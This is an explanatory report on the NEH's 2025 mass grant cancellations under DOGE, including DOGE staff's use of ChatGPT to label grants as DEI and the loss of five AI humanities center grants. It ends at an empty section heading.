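# The 2025 grant cancellations at the US National Endowment for the Humanities and their effect on AI-related grants

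## The NEH and its grants on artificial intelligence before 2025

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US federal agency that funds research, teaching and public programs in history, philosophy, literature and related fields. In April 2025, after a review by staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, the NEH cancelled more than a thousand grants. These included grants for new university centers studying the ethics and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). The agency made new AI awards within months, and in May 2026 a court ordered it to restore the cancelled grants. The AI funding affected was small, and it was recent, as the NEH had announced AI as a theme only in October 2023.

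### How the NEH chooses and pays for projects

Congress created the agency in 1965 and funds it through annual appropriations. The appropriation for fiscal 2024, which ended that September, was $207.0 million, the same as the year before (Loane 2024, *National Foundation on the Arts and Humanities*). The president appoints the chair to a four-year term, with Senate confirmation. Shelly Lowe, whom President Biden had nominated, became chair in February 2022.

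According to NEH's *Performance & Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the agency received over 4,600 applications that year and made 1,099 awards worth more than $159 million. About $67 million of this went to the state and territorial humanities councils, the nonprofits that run local programs. The remaining $92 million paid for 796 other grants, including those for AI.

According to NEH, applications first go to panels of three to six outside experts, who typically read 15 to 40 applications and rate each one from "Excellent" to "Not Competitive". Agency staff then draw up a list of recommendations, and the National Council on the Humanities, a board of 26 members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, votes on it. The chair makes the final decision and is not bound by this advice, but with narrow exceptions may not act on an application until the council has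 given its view. Roughly 16% of applications succeed across all programs.

An NEH grant runs for a fixed period, up to three years for the AI centers, and the government holds the money until the grantee needs it. Under the NEH's *General Terms and Conditions for Awards to Organizations* (2022), which cover awards issued from January 2022 through September 2024, a university may request only what it is about to spend and should pay the money out within three to five business days. At the end of September 2024, the NEH had $288.4 million at the Treasury for grant payments in future years, more than a full year's appropriation.

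A cancellation therefore takes away the unspent part of a grant. For example, a university that had properly spent $100,000 of a $500,000 award would keep that amount and lose the other $400,000. It would also generally have to cover any costs it incurred after the termination date that it could reasonably have avoided. A project that is still hiring its first staff can lose nearly the whole award.

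Under the same terms, the NEH could end a grant if the grantee broke its conditions, if the award "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities", or for "other reasonable cause". The agency would normally notify the grantee of the problem first and allow time to correct it. A grantee who lost an award had 30 days to ask the NEH's senior deputy chair for a review.

### The AI initiative of October 2023

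NEH (2023) announced its Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence initiative on October 30, 2023, and presented it as a response to the executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that Biden signed the same day. The agency wanted projects on the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, particularly those concerning truth, trust and democracy; safety and security; and privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also cited its founding law, which tasks it with making Americans "masters of their technology and not its unthinking servants".

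NEH published *Humanities Research Centers on Artificial Intelligence*, its first call for applications from institutions that wanted to found an AI center, on October 24, six days before the executive order. It was based on an earlier White House document, the 2023 update of the national strategic plan for AI research, which had called for work on AI's ethical, legal and societal implications.

In that call the agency asked especially for centers interested in equity, privacy or civil rights. Applicants had to show that their team represented diverse perspectives, including on race, gender and disability, and to describe how they would include underrepresented groups at every level of the center's work. Any application that discussed diversity therefore did so at least partly because the NEH had asked for it. DOGE staff later marked grants for cancellation under the label of diversity, equity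 and inclusion (DEI).

The initiative spanned several grant programs, some of them much older. NEH directed universities to the new centers program, which offered up to $750,000 per center, and individual scholars to fellowships, summer stipends and a program called Dangers and Opportunities of Technology. Teams could apply for money to plan an international project or hold a conference, and institutions could apply to run training courses.

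The Dangers and Opportunities of Technology program made the first large batch of awards in April 2024, giving 19 projects a total of $1.9 million, or about $100,000 each on average. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University received $74,928 to write a book on how US intelligence agencies use AI (NEH award list, 2024). The University of Connecticut received $137,974 for a podcast series and book chapters on how stories of slavery and servitude have shaped popular ideas about AI (CT Humanities, *National Endowment for the Humanities Awards $174,974 for Four Connecticut Projects*, 2024). Peter Asaro of the New School in New York received an award to research a book on the use of AI systems to manipulate and deceive people.

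Only part of the $1.9 million funded AI projects. Of the 19 projects described in NEH's *Announcing New ODH Awards (April 2024)* (2024), seven are explicitly about AI. An eighth, at Bucknell University, is closely related and studies how algorithmic decision tools affect people in and out of Pennsylvania's prisons. The others include a history of a Metrorail line near Washington, a study of the communities around the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico, and a book on how life-support machines changed death in America.

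The NEH also funded AI projects through individual grants in other programs. Eastern Connecticut State University received a grant to develop an AI-related humanities curriculum across five liberal arts colleges, and the Modern Language Association agreed with the NEH to hold a two-day meeting on how AI affects reading, writing and languages. In August 2024 the agency also funded a one-week course for teachers at the University of Kansas and software at the University of South Dakota that assigns subject tags to digitized collections. It gave $200,000 to University of Pennsylvania researchers comparing how large corporations develop, deploy and regulate AI in three countries.

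By then, the initiative had awarded approximately $3.7 million, according to NEH (2024). The agency did not break this figure down, but it probably left out technology projects unrelated to AI, because the new centers and all 19 technology grants together come to $4.6 million. In its March 2024 budget request, the *Fiscal Year 2025 Congressional Justification* (NEH, 2024), the agency proposed $7.1 million for AI projects out of a total of $200.1 million.

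### The five centers of August 2024

The largest AI grants went to the centers. The NEH had expected to fund two centers, for about $1 million in total. On August 27, 2024, it announced grants to five, totaling $2.72 million. That was about 7% of the funding round, which the NEH put at $37.5 million for 240 projects.

| Institution | Director | Subject | Outright funds | Matching funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
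| University of California, Davis | Colin Milburn | Democratization of AI | $499,717 | None |
| Bard College | Suzanne Kite | Indigenous protocols for AI | $500,000 | None |
| North Carolina State University | Veljko Dubljevic | Ethics of agent-based AI | $500,000 | None |
| University of Oklahoma | Hunter Heyck, Kim Marshall and Pete Froslie | Creativity and authenticity in generative AI | $498,129 | None |
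| University of Richmond | Lauren Tilton | Social, cultural and legal dimensions of AI, especially visual AI | $491,863 | $226,602 |
| Total | | | $2,489,709 | $226,602 |

The two totals add up to $2,716,311, which the agency rounded to $2.72 million. Outright funds carry no fundraising requirement, but Richmond could receive the $226,602 in matching funds only after raising the same amount from donors outside both the university and the federal government.

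Each center could receive up to $200,000 a year in outright funds for up to three years. The program funded only new centers, which had to be led by scholars in the humanities or closely related social sciences, though people from any discipline could take part. By the end of the first year, a center needed a leadership structure, a mission statement and a plan for continuing after the grant ended. It also had to carry out at least two scholarly activities, such as joint research, a lecture series or the training of younger scholars. Centers did not need a building, and the NEH mostly paid for people's time and the cost of bringing them together.

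The plans varied considerably within those rules. UC Davis promised six collaborative projects, three public workshops, a conference and an online handbook on civil rights and the democratization of AI. According to UC Davis, several of its offices also pledged their own money for the start-up period and for two years after the grant. Bard College's center, named Wihanble S'a after the Lakota word for dreamer, was to draw on Indigenous knowledge to develop guidelines for building AI. The college planned a dedicated facility for it, with fellowships and visiting scholars.

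The NC State center would study AI that acts in the world or converses with people, beginning with self-driving vehicles, large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and devices for elderly care. It would offer a graduate minor in AI ethics and a mentoring program for postdoctoral researchers. Its co-directors included a computer scientist and a law school professor, and NC State hoped to arrange an internship with the software company Red Hat.

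The University of Oklahoma had the most elaborate plan. *University of Oklahoma Launches Center with Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity Focus* (DeLozier, 2024) described six teams with 20 researchers from six of the university's colleges, and three conferences, one each fall from 2025 to 2027. One team would work with artists from Native American communities, whose work outsiders have long appropriated. The University of Richmond planned to serve a consortium of liberal arts colleges in the South, with research fellowships and grants for faculty who wanted to teach AI ethics. The NEH counted 16 colleges in the consortium, but the university counted 15 in its announcement, which NEH (2024) reposted.

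Very little of this was AI safety research in the technical sense, meaning work on making AI models behave as their developers intend or on testing them for dangerous abilities. The NEH's announcement describes no such proposal from any of the five centers. In a February 2024 presentation, NEH (2024) listed science research, quantitative social science, and advocacy or policy work among the things it does not support. "Safety and security" in the initiative meant the study of those subjects by philosophers, historians and legal scholars. Some projects, such as Asaro's book on manipulation and NC State's work on language models, were close to the concerns of technical researchers. A few also had practical elements. UC Davis, for example, wanted to experiment with AI systems to test democratic ways of governing them.

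Half a million dollars was a lot for people doing this kind of work. Oklahoma's $498,129 was the second-largest NEH grant that any professor at the university had ever received, according to OU Daily, the campus newspaper, and the largest was $500,000. Dubljevic told Techstrong AI (2024) that most AI funding went to basic science or to developing the technology, and that "there wasn't much support" for ethical and philosophical reflection on AI before the NEH's program. But Dubljevic had just won a grant and had every reason to praise the program, and there were other funders. The National Science Foundation had paid for most of Dubljevic's earlier research, and Milburn at UC Davis had led projects funded by that agency and the Mellon Foundation.

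Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, was skeptical of the grants. He complained to Techstrong AI that too many academic centers look only at AI's hypothetical downsides, and hoped that taxpayers were funding something more balanced. It was too early to tell whether they were, because the centers had published plans but almost no work.

They also had different timetables, because the NEH allowed any start date between October 1, 2024 and September 1, 2025. UC Davis planned to launch in October 2024, and Bard planned to begin research that fall. The University of Richmond said its center would open in the fall of 2025. Heyck expected Oklahoma's first money on July 1, 2025, but the NEH cancelled the grant three months before that date.

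Meanwhile, NEH's *Humanities Research Centers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) invited applications in a second competition for centers, under a program whose wording the agency later changed. Applications were due on December 11, 2024, almost six weeks before Donald Trump returned to office.

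## March to June 2025: a new chair, the mass cancellation and the staff cuts

Shelly Lowe left the NEH on March 12, 2025, eleven months before the end of a four-year term. An agency spokesperson confirmed that Lowe left "at the direction of President Trump", according to Native News Online's *Trump Removes Navajo Shelly Lowe as Chair*. Lowe (2025) later told California legislators that the final day was March 10. Michael McDonald, the agency's general counsel, became acting chair until the Senate could confirm a successor.

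Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders that day. They belonged to DOGE's Small Agencies Team, which Cavanaugh led. He later testified that the team's purpose was to reduce spending on "useless small agencies". Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or had any experience with humanities grants. Within about three weeks they had cancelled nearly every open grant that the NEH had made under Biden.

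Most of the detail about those weeks comes from a lawsuit that scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grantees brought in May 2025. Their lawyers obtained thousands of documents and questioned officials under oath. The federal judge, McMahon, reconstructed the events from this record in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) is one side's selection of the evidence, although much of it is the officials' own testimony.

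### How the NEH and DOGE selected grants

The selection of grants to cancel began before DOGE arrived. On January 20, his first day back in office, Trump ordered agencies to end grants for DEI and "environmental justice" and to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff then reviewed every award made since January 2021 and rated its connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A".

McDonald would probably have ended some of these grants without DOGE. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Videotaped Deposition of Michael P. McDonald* (2026), he agreed that the agency would more than likely have wanted to terminate anything with a high rating. Even that would have been unusual. He thought the NEH had terminated fewer than half a dozen grants in his previous 22 years there, and he knew of none ended over a change in priorities.

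Before the March 12 meeting, Fox had also done his own search of public descriptions of NEH grants, looking for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that the labels were subjective. His list had no corresponding terms for majority groups, such as "white" or "heterosexual". Some of his words also described work that Congress had specifically asked for, because the NEH's founding law directs it to support projects on the culture of minority and tribal communities.

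On March 13, Adam Wolfson, the NEH's assistant chair for programs, sent DOGE the staff ratings. Fox treated a grant as DEI if staff had flagged it at any level. For the 1,162 grants that staff had marked "N/A", he gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" and to use fewer than 120 characters. Neither he nor Cavanaugh looked at the applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites.

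Fox did not tell ChatGPT what he meant by DEI, and testified that he did not know how it interpreted the term. His question was also very broad, because almost any project about a community or a culture relates to diversity in some way. In another set of queries he asked for an answer "from the perspective of someone looking to identify DEI grants", which encouraged ChatGPT to answer yes.

The resulting spreadsheet marked 1,057 grants as DEI. Fox gave each one either a note that NEH staff had identified it or a short "DEI rationale" from ChatGPT. The final spreadsheet combined the staff ratings with ChatGPT's output, although TribLive reported that DOGE used ChatGPT instead of the staff ratings.

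One of the 1,057 was a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana. NEH staff had marked it "N/A". The description Fox submitted to ChatGPT called the massacre the worst incident of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction and mentioned its legacy for Black civil rights. ChatGPT answered yes, because the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". DOGE cancelled the grant. When the plaintiffs' lawyers later questioned Fox, he agreed with ChatGPT's answer because the film focused on one race. McDonald disagreed, testifying that a historical examination of such an event "is not pushing an agenda of DEI".

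Fox and McDonald could argue about what DEI means in that case, but other verdicts make little sense under any definition. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that restated the description and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for a project to digitize antique books with movable flaps, which it described as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

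Fox testified that he and Cavanaugh read every description themselves, edited ChatGPT's answers and used them only to explain their views to McDonald and Wolfson. The documents only partly support this. In the final spreadsheet, the explanation for a Modern Language Association grant for workshops on linking humanities courses to careers matches ChatGPT's answer except for the opening "Yes". The plaintiffs say that Fox copied all the explanations word for word.

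The DEI label made only a limited difference, because most grants without it were cancelled too. About 400 grants had no DEI label, and DOGE treated those as wasteful unless they fit the new administration's priorities. McDonald and Wolfson could propose exceptions, but only for grants about the American Revolution or ones whose cancellation "would not reflect well" on the administration. They could not propose exceptions for grants with the label, which therefore had essentially no chance of surviving. About 40 grants survived, or about one in ten of those without the label, and most were archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

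### Who made the decision

The government argued in court that the cancellations were a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending, and that McDonald had made the final decision. Fox testified that he and Cavanaugh had only offered their views. Some evidence supports this account. On February 26, Trump had given agency heads 30 days to review their existing grants in consultation with DOGE and end them where appropriate. McDonald also shared some of DOGE's aims, and testified that they wanted "a clean slate" after the Biden years.

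But the emails from the last few days are hard to reconcile with it. On March 31, Fox wrote to McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top on this" and asked whether he was still on their side. Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. Fox then told McDonald and Wolfson to pick out the "N/A" grants that did not seem to conflict with the administration's priorities, and said that DOGE would cancel the rest.

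McDonald objected on April 1. He described the "N/A" grants as "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI" and asked Fox to let projects continue where the spreadsheet showed no real DEI component. But in the same email he wrote that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. McDonald did not know at the time that the explanations came from ChatGPT.

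This email is strong evidence that DOGE made the decision, because McDonald wrote it before anyone had sued over the cancellations and had no obvious reason to understate his own authority. Other officials said the same. Brett Bobley, the NEH's chief information officer, told one group of grantees that "DOGE did indeed cancel your award" and that staff had not realized it was happening.

The White House's role in the decision is less clear. NEH's *Talking Points for 4/9/25 NCH Meeting* (2026), prepared for a meeting of the National Council on the Humanities a week later, attributes the cancellations to the White House, "as communicated to us through DOGE". The NEH's leaders may therefore have known what the White House wanted only from the two men who had just exaggerated its involvement.

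### The termination letters

Fox wrote the letters with a DOGE lawyer, Justin Aimonetti, and typed in McDonald's signature. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name. Fox emailed the letters between April 1 and April 3, most on April 2, from a Microsoft account he controlled outside the NEH's email system. McDonald could not recall anyone from outside the agency carrying out its work in this way before.

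The copy of McDonald's *Notice of Grant Termination* (2025) sent to the American Council of Learned Societies cites 2 CFR 200.340, the section of the federal grant rules that lists when an agency may end an award. One permitted ground is that the award no longer serves the agency's priorities, if the grant's terms allow termination for that reason. NEH's terms allowed it, and DOGE reused their wording about "needs and priorities" and "reasonable cause".

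DOGE's stated reason was that the NEH was redirecting its funding "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It also claimed that a February 19 executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy required the NEH to stop everything the law did not oblige it to do. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, the order does not mention the NEH. The letter does not mention DEI, even though DOGE had spent much of the previous three weeks sorting grants by that label. Its only details about the recipient's project are a name and an application number.

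DOGE wrote that "exceptional circumstances" made the NEH's usual advance notice impossible, but its only explanation was that the cancellation was urgent for the administration.

The plaintiffs describe the letters as substantially the same boilerplate, which seems right, though there were small differences. A version dated April 1, which McMahon reproduced in full, also accuses the recipient of materially failing to comply with the terms of the grant, but doesn't name any failure. In the April 2 copy, someone had deleted most of this accusation and left an ungrammatical sentence. That copy also gives two termination dates, April 2 in its first paragraph and April 1 in its last substantive one.

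### How many grants, and how much money

Several totals for the cancellations are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Origin | What it covers | State humanities councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,200 grants | National Humanities Alliance, April 2025 | Early outside estimate | Not specified |
| 1,220 grants | Fox, April 3, 2025 | Grants to organizations | Not specified |
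| Roughly 1,400 grants | NEH, April 9, 2025 | Grants to individuals, institutions and councils | Included |
| More than 1,400 grants | Court, May 2026 | Grants at issue in the lawsuit | Excluded |
| $322 million | Cavanaugh, March 12, 2025 | Unspent money in 1,295 Biden-era grants | Not specified |
| $163 million | DOGE, May 20, 2025 | Claimed savings | Not specified |
| Over $100 million | Court, May 2026 | Grants at issue in the lawsuit | Excluded |

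The lower counts of grants are broadly consistent with the higher ones. The National Humanities Alliance, a coalition that lobbies for the NEH, made its estimate from outside the agency within days of the letters, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *At least 1,200 grants canceled as NEH cuts target humanities across U.S* (2025) reported. Fox's count leaves out fellowships and other awards to individuals. DOGE's cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants. If the 40 or so grants that were spared came off those lists, about 1,440 remained, which is the approximate total that McDonald accepted in his testimony.

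On April 2, DOGE also ended the five-year operating grants of the state humanities councils, according to Senator Reed's office (2025). There are 56 of these councils in the states and other jurisdictions. McMahon's totals exclude their grants because a separate case in Oregon covers them.

The sums vary mainly because a grant's full value can be much larger than the amount still unpaid. The cancellation list, NEH's *NEH Grants* (2026), gives the two amounts in separate columns. For example, New York University had already received $83,830 of a $150,000 grant to excavate an ancient Egyptian brewery, so cancelling it saved at most $66,170. Some grants on the list had already been paid in full. DOGE cancelled a $75,000 award for fieldwork at a school in Ecuador after Teachers College at Columbia University had received all of it.

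Even the column for remaining money is not fully reliable. It shows $25,000 remaining on William Goldstein's grant for a biography of the activist Larry Kramer, but according to McMahon, the NEH had only $10,000 left to pay.

Cavanaugh's $322 million was explicitly a count of unspent money, which he thought the government could "presumably" claw back. He compiled it before DOGE had selected any grants for cancellation. It is more than the $288.4 million that the NEH had at the Treasury for all future grant payments six months earlier, so it probably covers almost everything the agency still owed, including money for the state councils. DOGE's later figure of $163 million better indicates what it believed it had saved, but DOGE did not show how it calculated that figure. The court's "over $100 million" is a minimum and is consistent with DOGE's figure, but McMahon did not specify whether it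 was the full value of the awards or the unspent part.

Totals of $363 million and $427 million have also appeared. Both are well above the Treasury balance, so they most likely count full awards, including money grantees had already spent, and may also include the state councils. Neither total is a reliable measure of savings.

### Staff cuts and new priorities

The NEH was losing its staff at the same time. On April 1, employees learned that DOGE had recommended cutting 70 to 80 percent of them, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office. According to McDonald's notes for the April 9 council meeting, DOGE told the agency on April 2 to consider eliminating up to 95 percent of its workforce, and the agency's leaders worked to limit the reduction to 70 percent, from 183 people to roughly 50.

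Late on April 3, the agency emailed staff to put them on immediate paid leave, The Public's Radio reported in *National Endowment for the Humanities staff put on immediate leave*. By the next day, 75 percent of staff were on leave, according to the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*.

The layoffs took effect on June 10. AFGE, the union that represents NEH workers, counted 108 people laid off, or two-thirds of the workforce. *National Endowment for the Humanities staff dwindles* (Akers, 2025) gave a similar figure of about 100. But 108 is 59 percent of the 183 people on the payroll in April. If the union's fraction is right, around 20 others had already left by June and about 54 remained after the layoffs, which is close to McDonald's target. In August, the agency merged its seven grantmaking offices into four divisions (NEH, *NEH Announces Reorganization of its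 Grantmaking Offices, Programs, and Personnel*, 2025).

According to McDonald's notes, the agency also planned to replace more than 35 grant programs with fewer than a dozen and concentrate on large awards, many of them connected to the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence in 2026. It and the National Endowment for the Arts would commission statues and run programs for the National Garden of American Heroes, Trump's planned sculpture park of famous Americans. The notes give no budget for the garden and do not trace money to it from particular cancelled grants, but Fox testified that the review was partly meant to redirect funds to the garden and other "America-first priorities".

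By April 9 the agency had already suspended or retired more than a dozen programs. Two of them, Dangers and Opportunities of Technology and the summer stipends, had been part of the AI initiative. The AI centers program was not on the list.

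## The AI-related grants that were cancelled

DOGE cancelled the grants of all five AI centers that the NEH had funded in August 2024. The American Historical Association's *Exhibit 25* (2026), part of the evidence in the lawsuit, lists all five as terminated effective April 2, 2025. It identifies each grant by contact person, institution and grant number rather than project title, but there is little doubt about which ones belong to the AI centers. Exactly five of the grant numbers begin with RAI, and they belong to UC Davis, Bard College, NC State, the University of Oklahoma and the University of Richmond.

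The directors at Oklahoma and Richmond also publicly confirmed losing their grants, and a partner organization described a loss that was almost certainly the Bard grant. The list is the main evidence for the cancellations at NC State and UC Davis.

Together the five centers could have lost at most $2.49 million in outright funds, plus Richmond's matching funds. The actual loss was probably smaller, because UC Davis and Bard had planned to start work in the fall of 2024 and had probably spent some of their money by April.

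### What happened to each center

The University of Oklahoma probably lost its whole award of $498,129, because Heyck had not expected the first payment until July. Heyck told OU Daily that the center would also be unable to hold its three planned annual conferences, which would have covered themes such as trust, fakery and plagiarism.

The termination letter went to Joe Johnson, a university award coordinator, rather than to Heyck. Johnson is also listed as the contact for Oklahoma's center on the court list, which is some evidence that the list is accurate. Heyck called the misdirected letter an example of "cutting with a chainsaw not a scalpel".

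Some of Heyck's colleagues lost much less because their projects were older. Raina Heaton, who was putting a museum's Native American language collection online, expected to lose $71,244 of a $345,494 grant, or about a fifth. Carrie Schroeder expected to lose roughly $100,000 of $349,887 for a collection of texts in Coptic, the last form of the ancient Egyptian language. Both projects had started at least 21 months before the cancellation, while the AI center had not yet held its first event.

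At the University of Richmond, Tilton's group had spent two years preparing to open its center in the fall of 2025. In early April, Tilton received a letter ending the $491,863 award immediately, according to Michigan Public's *Where did U.S. humanities grants go?*, a report by NPR. Tilton said the 15 colleges involved would go ahead and look for private philanthropy, but that the change in funding "really slows us down". It is unclear whether Richmond or Oklahoma had found other money by spring 2026.

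The evidence for Bard College is less direct. Candice Hopkins directs the Forge Project, a Native-led arts organization that works with Bard's Wihanble S'a Center. She told the news outlet ICT that artist-led research centers at Bard had "completely lost all of their federal support after the grant was awarded". Hopkins did not name the center, but its director, Suzanne Kite, is an artist, and its grant is on the court list.

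On July 1, 2025, Bard College announced that its center had received a $93,000 grant from the Wagner Foundation, a Boston-area nonprofit. The grant was less than a fifth of the NEH award. It supports "Cosmologyscape", a public art project in which Kite and the artist Alisha Wormsley turn dreams submitted by the public into quilting patterns. It does not really replace the NEH award, which funded the center to develop guidelines for building AI.

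The Wiháŋble S’a Center was still active on March 2, 2026, when it held an open house with hide tanning, a shared meal and a presentation of its latest research. Its website still describes it as an NEH research center on AI, but that is weak evidence that it still had the grant, as the text may predate the cancellation. The center also belongs to Abundant Intelligences, a wider research program on Indigenous knowledge and AI, so it did not depend on the NEH for all its academic connections.

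At NC State, Dubljevic's group continues as the Centering AI in Society and Ethics (CASE) Initiative. Its *Organizational Team* page lists Dubljevic as founding director, with core faculty from computer science, law, English and communication and many affiliates from other departments. The page does not mention the NEH. The postdoctoral researchers on it belong to Dubljevic's own research group, which studies the ethics of AI and neuroscience. The people the grant would have brought together are therefore still in contact, but it is unclear who pays for the initiative or how much of the planned work on self-driving vehicles, language models and elderly care has gone ahead.

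The outcome at UC Davis is the least clear. Its grant of $499,717 is on the court list, and nothing suggests that DOGE spared it. Several university offices had pledged their own money to the center, but it is unclear whether they provided it once the federal money was gone, or what happened to the planned workshops, conference and handbook.

### Other AI grants on the list

DOGE cancelled at least 14 other AI-related grants, or at least 19 including the centers. This count includes a grant if its title or description names AI or a particular form of it, such as ChatGPT, or if it matches a project that the NEH or the recipient had announced as being about AI. The true number is probably higher, because the court list gives only a name and a number for more than 250 fellowships and other awards to individuals, and the AI initiative had encouraged scholars to apply for these awards.

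For 12 of the 14, the spreadsheet in the American Historical Association's *Exhibit 39* (2026) has descriptions and sums.

| Recipient | Project | Approved | Paid out | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | How generative AI imitates language and art | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| University of South Dakota | Software for tagging digitized texts | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| West Virginia University | AI in the liberal arts curriculum | $149,574 | $0 | $149,574 |
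| California State University, Dominguez Hills | New teachers' understanding of ChatGPT | $144,151 | $0 | $141,252 |
| University of Connecticut | Slavery and popular ideas about AI | $137,974 | $0 | $137,974 |
| New York University | Machine listening | $149,991 | $35,749 | $114,242 |
| Montclair State University | Artists and generative AI | $74,999 | $0 | $74,999 |
| New School | Manipulation and deception by AI | $74,991 | $0 | $74,991 |
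| Arizona State University | AI in US intelligence agencies | $74,928 | $0 | $68,915 |
| University of Pennsylvania | Generative AI and creative workers | $149,971 | $74,676 | $47,135 |
| Hispanic Society of America | AI-aided study of materials in art | $149,785 | $81,017 | $43,521 |
| University of Puget Sound | Existential philosophy and AI | $147,840 | $104,658 | $43,182 |
| Total | | $1,654,204 | $296,100 | $1,295,785 |

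The last column includes only money the NEH had already committed, which for four of the grants was somewhat less than the approved amount.

Eight of the 12 recipients had received nothing. Some were only just starting, and West Virginia's project was not due to begin until September 2025. Others may already have done work, because a university can pay its researchers first and bill the NEH later. The Rutgers project had officially been running for 18 months without drawing any money. These recipients could therefore lose at most $1.3 million of the committed funds, and any bills still outstanding in April would have reduced that loss.

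The remaining grants of the 14 are for the University of Kansas course and the Eastern Connecticut curriculum. The court list doesn't include their titles or amounts, but both are easy to identify because Eastern Connecticut has only one grant on the list and only one of the two Kansas grants dates from 2024.

An untitled 2024 grant to the University of Pennsylvania may be the $200,000 grant for comparing how corporations handle AI in three countries, but the match is too uncertain to include in the count. The Modern Language Association's meeting on AI does not appear to be on the list, possibly because the meeting had already ended.

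A looser definition would include several more grants. Bucknell University's study of algorithms in Pennsylvania's prisons had $146,101 left. Northeastern University had $150,000 for using computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, to find handwritten notes in early printed books. The spreadsheet does not use the term AI for either project.

Some of these grants predate the AI initiative. The Hispanic Society's project, which uses spectral imaging to work out where the materials in artworks came from, began in 2021. The Rutgers and Puget Sound projects began on October 1, 2023, four weeks before the NEH announced the initiative. By April 2025 Puget Sound had received about 70 percent of its award and the Hispanic Society more than half, so they lost much less than the newer projects did.

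### Was AI the target?

The termination letters contain no reason specific to AI. OU Daily obtained the letters for three other Oklahoma projects and found the same language that the AI center received. The Hoya, a student newspaper at Georgetown University, quoted the same sentence about "the President's agenda" from letters ending grants there for Coptic linguistics and for a summer institute on philosophical debates about slavery.

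DOGE's working files are more informative. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT appeared to have flagged as DEI an AI ethics center whose work included "AI-based technologies for eldercare". This was almost certainly NC State's center. Eldercare has little to do with DEI as the administration usually meant it, but ChatGPT often labeled projects as DEI because of a slight connection. For example, the Roswell Museum was cleaning and rehousing about 1,500 objects after a flood, and ChatGPT tied the project to DEI because the grant would support an intern (American Historical Association, *Exhibit 21*, 2026).

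The connection to DEI was more obvious for a few AI grants. Fox's search terms included "indigenous" and "tribal", according to the American Historical Association's *NEH Discovery Documents & Deposition Videos*, and Bard had described its center's subject as Indigenous protocols for AI. Among the 12 grants in the table, the Connecticut project concerned slavery, the Dominguez Hills project studied "culturally and linguistically diverse classrooms", and the Rutgers project had "Design Justice" in its title. DOGE may well have classed all of these as DEI.

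The other nine descriptions have little or no such wording. The South Dakota grant was for making old texts easier to search, and the Puget Sound grant was for a book on existentialism and robots. ChatGPT might have linked these to DEI too, but DOGE did not need a link to cancel them, because it also cancelled nearly every grant that had no DEI label.

The NEH had told applicants for the centers to discuss diversity, but this is unlikely to have contributed much to the loss of their grants, because neither DOGE's staff nor ChatGPT saw the applications. What applicants wrote about including underrepresented groups could have influenced the outcome only through the ratings by NEH staff, who may have known the applications better.

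DOGE cancelled all 19 projects that the NEH had chosen in April 2024 for its Dangers and Opportunities of Technology program, though only seven were explicitly about AI. Because the projects were chosen in the same competition, they allow a fairly direct comparison, which suggests that DOGE was not targeting AI research. The other 12 included a history of the Metrorail line near Washington, whose grant had only $746 left to pay out, a history of life support, a study of the Arecibo Observatory and a book about Google's first data center.

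Across the agency, DOGE cancelled about 97 percent of the grants it considered. If it had picked them at random at that rate, all five AI centers would still have lost their grants nearly nine times out of ten, so the loss of all five is hardly any evidence of hostility to AI. The NEH also kept the AI centers program when it dropped others that April, which would be odd if the administration had wanted the agency to stop funding research on AI.

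The best explanation for the cancellation of the AI-related grants is that nearly all grants were cancelled. The DEI label probably made a small difference because it ruled out an exception, but few AI grants would have qualified for one anyway. The American Historical Association's *Exhibit 32* (2026) lists 29 grants to keep, including editions of the papers of Albert Einstein, John Adams and the social reformer Jane Addams.

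Tilton thought a grant's connection to AI should have been a reason to keep it. Tilton told NPR that the Richmond center would have furthered the president's agenda, and pointed to Trump's executive orders on AI. In Tilton's view, the government was cutting research and teaching that the government itself considered central to the country's future. DOGE had no exception for work on the administration's technology priorities. It gave the NEH's staff, who might have made Tilton's argument, about three weeks and very little say.

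## New AI awards and the court order to restore the old grants, May 2025 to December 2026

The NEH was making new grants for work on AI within about five weeks of the termination letters. On May 8, 2025, it announced $9.55 million for 68 projects (National Endowment for the Humanities, *NEH Announces $9.55 Million for 68 Humanities Projects*, 2025). The University of Wisconsin-Madison received $149,999 for an undergraduate certificate in AI and data ethics. Georgetown University received $150,000 to study how the algorithmic software used in American classrooms affects learning.

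The Georgetown project is a borderline case because the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Grant Awards and Offers, May 2025* (2025) describes it without using the term AI. Its money came from Dangers and Opportunities of Technology, a program the agency had suspended or retired by April 9. The program had funded 19 projects in April 2024, but this was its only award in May 2025. The NEH was probably finishing work on applications it already had rather than reviving the program.

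### Five more centers

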